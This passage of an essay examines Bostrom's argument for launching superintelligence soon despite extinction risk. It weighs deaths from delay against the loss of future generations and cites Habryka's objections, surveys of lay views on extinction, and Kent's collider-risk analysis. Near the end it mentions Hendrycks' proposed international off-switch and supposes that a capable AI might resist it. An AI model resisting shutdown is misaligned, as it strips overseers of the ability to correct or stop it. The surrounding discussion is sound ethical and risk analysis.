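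The commenter tried to answer the obvious objections to the deal. A lottery could pick the survivors to make it fairer, and it could pick whole groups of relatives and friends to avoid splitting families. The survivors could also receive every other benefit of superintelligence. Even with these changes, the commenter maintained, the deal would be horrible and the launch would be worse.

Bostrom denied that his model showed a 97% risk to be acceptable. He also gave two reasons why someone might treat the cases differently. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leads to radically unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians think that inequality matters in itself. There may also be a moral difference between "going out and killing" a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are otherwise equivalent.

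The point about inequality exposes a gap in the argument. The launch is worse than the deal in that it may leave no survivors. But the deal is more unequal, since most people lose everything while a minority gains centuries of life, and people's horror at the deal may come from that inequality. If so, they need not feel the same horror about the launch. The commenter thought the argument still held despite this reply but did not explain why.

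Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing. It may excuse a bystander, or perhaps a government that declines to stop AI development, but a company that launches a superintelligence is acting, as a surgeon is when making an incision. We can also change the deal to remove the difference. Suppose a company knew that its launch would release a gas that killed a random 97% of people as a side effect. Nobody would be hunting down victims, and the company would still be continuing technological progress, but few people would think the launch permissible.

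The same comparison applies to smaller risks. The commenter noted that if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic timing model favours a launch when the risk is still 32%. The equivalent deal would kill about 2.6 billion people. Even a 1% risk is equivalent to 82 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. But ordinary causes kill that many people every 16 months. Stating the risk as a number of deaths makes its size easier to grasp, but people can state the harm of waiting the same way.

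### What a patient leaves behind

When a patient dies in surgery, their children, friends and society live on. Many patients take comfort in that, and some accept risks partly for the sake of the people they would leave behind. Extinction would kill those people too and end the society. A commenter on Bostrom's post asked what parent would take such a gamble with their children's lives, let alone with their children's chance to have children of their own.

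Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the most sustained version of this objection. He compared Bostrom's starting point to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others they kill to do it, an attitude he called "deeply sociopathic". He later explained that he was objecting to the view that only existing people's welfare counts, regardless of what those people want for the future.

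Habryka also argued that if earlier generations had followed this view, they would have risked extinction for even a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Suppose people in 1800 had found an elixir with a 4% chance of keeping everyone alive for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of poisoning the whole world. Bostrom's basic formula would have favoured drinking it, and if they had, almost certainly nobody would have been born since.

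People in 1800 had no such elixir, so the example does not show that Bostrom is wrong about AI. But it shows that by counting only existing people, he leaves out the future people whose existence the gamble would put at risk. In 1800 those future people included us, and we have some reason to be glad that nobody then could take the gamble.

Bostrom defended his approach partly by describing how societies already make decisions. Voters and governments, he wrote, give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much more to living people in other countries. Governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the present population, and often leave their successors heavily in debt. He argued that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes these decisions better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live, though he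 did not claim that societies follow any one moral theory.

Habryka agreed that people do not care equally about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He thought nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. In his view, governments neglect the distant future mainly because they cannot predict it. Extinction is an exception, since anyone can predict that a country with no people will no longer exist.

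### How bad people think extinction would be

Another commenter disputed Habryka's claim, citing falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions and a psychological study. The study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), adapted one of Parfit's thought experiments. The researchers asked people to compare three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of people or everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, and the researchers then asked those participants whether the gap was larger between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

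The first gap is much larger if only deaths count, but someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will choose the second, because survivors can recover from the 80% catastrophe. Parfit thought the second gap was greater but correctly expected most people to disagree. The table shows how many chose the second gap in each version of the question.

| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
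|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version resembles Habryka's question to the politician. In both groups, fewer than half thought that the last 20% of people losing their fertility was worse than the first 80% losing theirs. Participants may still have thought both outcomes were terrible, as Habryka predicted.

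The last row is more awkward for Bostrom. He expects a successful superintelligence to bring a future far longer and better than the present, and most people judged extinction to be uniquely bad in that situation. Such a future makes the gamble more attractive to people who might live to enjoy it, but it also increases what later generations would lose if the gamble failed. Bostrom leaves those generations out, so he counts only the first effect.

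More recent surveys suggest that people's concern about extinction is real but limited. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between a fifth and just over a quarter thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

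Of 185 Americans asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. Another group, asked to rank it against seven other issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

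Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This roughly halved the median threshold for extinction, from 20% in the comparison group to 9.5%, but made no clear difference to how participants ranked extinction against other problems. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change the ranking either.

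These surveys only partly support each side of the LessWrong argument. Most people care whether humanity survives, so a calculation that gives its survival no weight misrepresents their values. But they do not seem to give it the overwhelming weight that some philosophers do. Respondents answered questions about spending and priorities, and none had to choose between a longer life and a safer future.

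### How much longer concern for the future would justify waiting

A calculation can include this concern without adopting the impersonal view. If people now alive want humanity to continue, that wish is one of their own interests, and a person-affecting view that includes people's wishes should count it. One commenter on Bostrom's post supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and used Bostrom's basic timing model to calculate how long they could then wait.

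With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people who care only about themselves is eight months away. If they give up a tenth of their life expectancy, going from 1,120 years to 1,008, they can wait about 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The table applies the same model to other sacrifices.

| Life expectancy given up | Delay | Risk at launch | Share of people now alive who die before launch |
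|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.4 years | 14% | 8% |
| 5% | 7.3 years | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 11 years | 6% | 24% |
| 25% | 20 years | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 38 years | 0.4% | 62% |

The first sacrifices reduce risk the most. Giving up 1% of life expectancy, or about 11 years out of 1,120, removes nearly five percentage points of risk. Later reductions require giving up far more years, and far more people die waiting for them.

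The last column overstates those deaths because Bostrom assumes too high a death rate. At today's rate, fewer than one person in ten would die during an 11-year delay, and a delay of about that length might require little or no sacrifice from people now alive.

The commenter called the method crude. Its 10% sacrifice is not based on anything people have said or done, and waiting helps future generations only if safety research makes progress. Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, but on Ord's figures these would add only about one percentage point of extinction risk over 11 years, while the delay removes about 12.

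A full impersonal view would justify far longer delays. As Schubert and colleagues note, Bostrom once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ human lives are still to come, more than a million for every person now alive. About 62 million existing people would die during a year's delay. If future lives counted as much as existing ones, that delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 1 in 160 million. If a successful launch would have given each of the people who died 1,400 years, or about 19 ordinary lifetimes, the risk would still need to fall by only about 1 in 8 million.

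Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say we should hurry because every year of delay puts another galaxy beyond humanity's reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that extinction would lose all the galaxies, so people who care about the cosmic future should be especially careful. Bostrom made much the same argument in his 2003 paper.

Physicists had a smaller version of this dispute around 2000, when critics worried that a new particle collider might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One team of physicists calculated that the risk was below 1 in 50 million, a level no hospital would worry about for a single patient. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Adrian Kent pointed out that with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths, not counting people not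 yet born. He accepted that the actual risk was probably small or zero, but argued that people generally underestimate how bad extinction would be.

These calculations depend on the claim that creating a happy person is good in the same way as saving one, which many philosophers reject. A couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child, and it seems odd to treat that decision like a death. The figure of 10¹⁶ is also speculative, and a large enough number of possible people can outweigh almost any present need. Someone who rejects the huge numbers can still care whether their grandchildren have a world to live in, and the 10% sacrifice is meant to represent a modest concern of that kind.

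### Losses that waiting makes permanent

A decision never to build superintelligence might be irreversible too. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He thinks this could happen through simple procrastination, but also if everyone involved acted consistently. Leaders are usually neither very old nor very ill, so a delay of several decades may suit them. By the time it ends, new, healthy leaders will have taken over and may want several more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about it under a single dominant power or a world body with wide discretion.

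Even many supporters of a ban do not want to give up superintelligence permanently. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If the treaty lasted forever, people would lose whatever benefits they hoped to gain by waiting.

Unlike extinction, a ban can still be undone, because it lasts only as long as each new generation enforces it. If governments had a 2% chance each year of lifting a ban or failing to enforce it, the ban would have an 87% chance of ending within a century. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used a model of building on wild land to show that people who expect to learn more later have an extra reason to prefer a choice they can reverse. Safety research is meant to provide that kind of knowledge, so their reasoning favours waiting.

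The advantage of waiting would shrink if civilisation might collapse in the meantime. Bostrom pointed out in the comments that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for people now alive, even if humanity eventually recovered. Another commenter thought that humanity would probably rebuild after such a disaster, and that a dictatorship without superintelligence would not last forever, so concern for the long-term future gives little reason to rush. These claims are compatible, because Bostrom was discussing people now alive and the commenter was discussing the future of the species.

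Developers could also try to make a launch reversible. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch that would let countries shut down dangerous AI systems everywhere at once. They acknowledge it might be hard to use, since people could come to depend on the systems for power supplies and other essentials, and a capable AI might resist. A working off-switch would make a launch much more like a treatment that doctors can stop, but developers would need to know that it worked before the AI was powerful enough to defeat it.

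Waiting is as irreversible as a failed launch for the people who die during the delay. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are permanent, and lifting a ban in 2060 would not help someone who died in 2040. If a launch this year would have succeeded and given a woman of 85 several more centuries, she would probably die during a ten-year delay and lose all of them. She would lose as much as in a failed launch, except that her children and grandchildren could still be alive.
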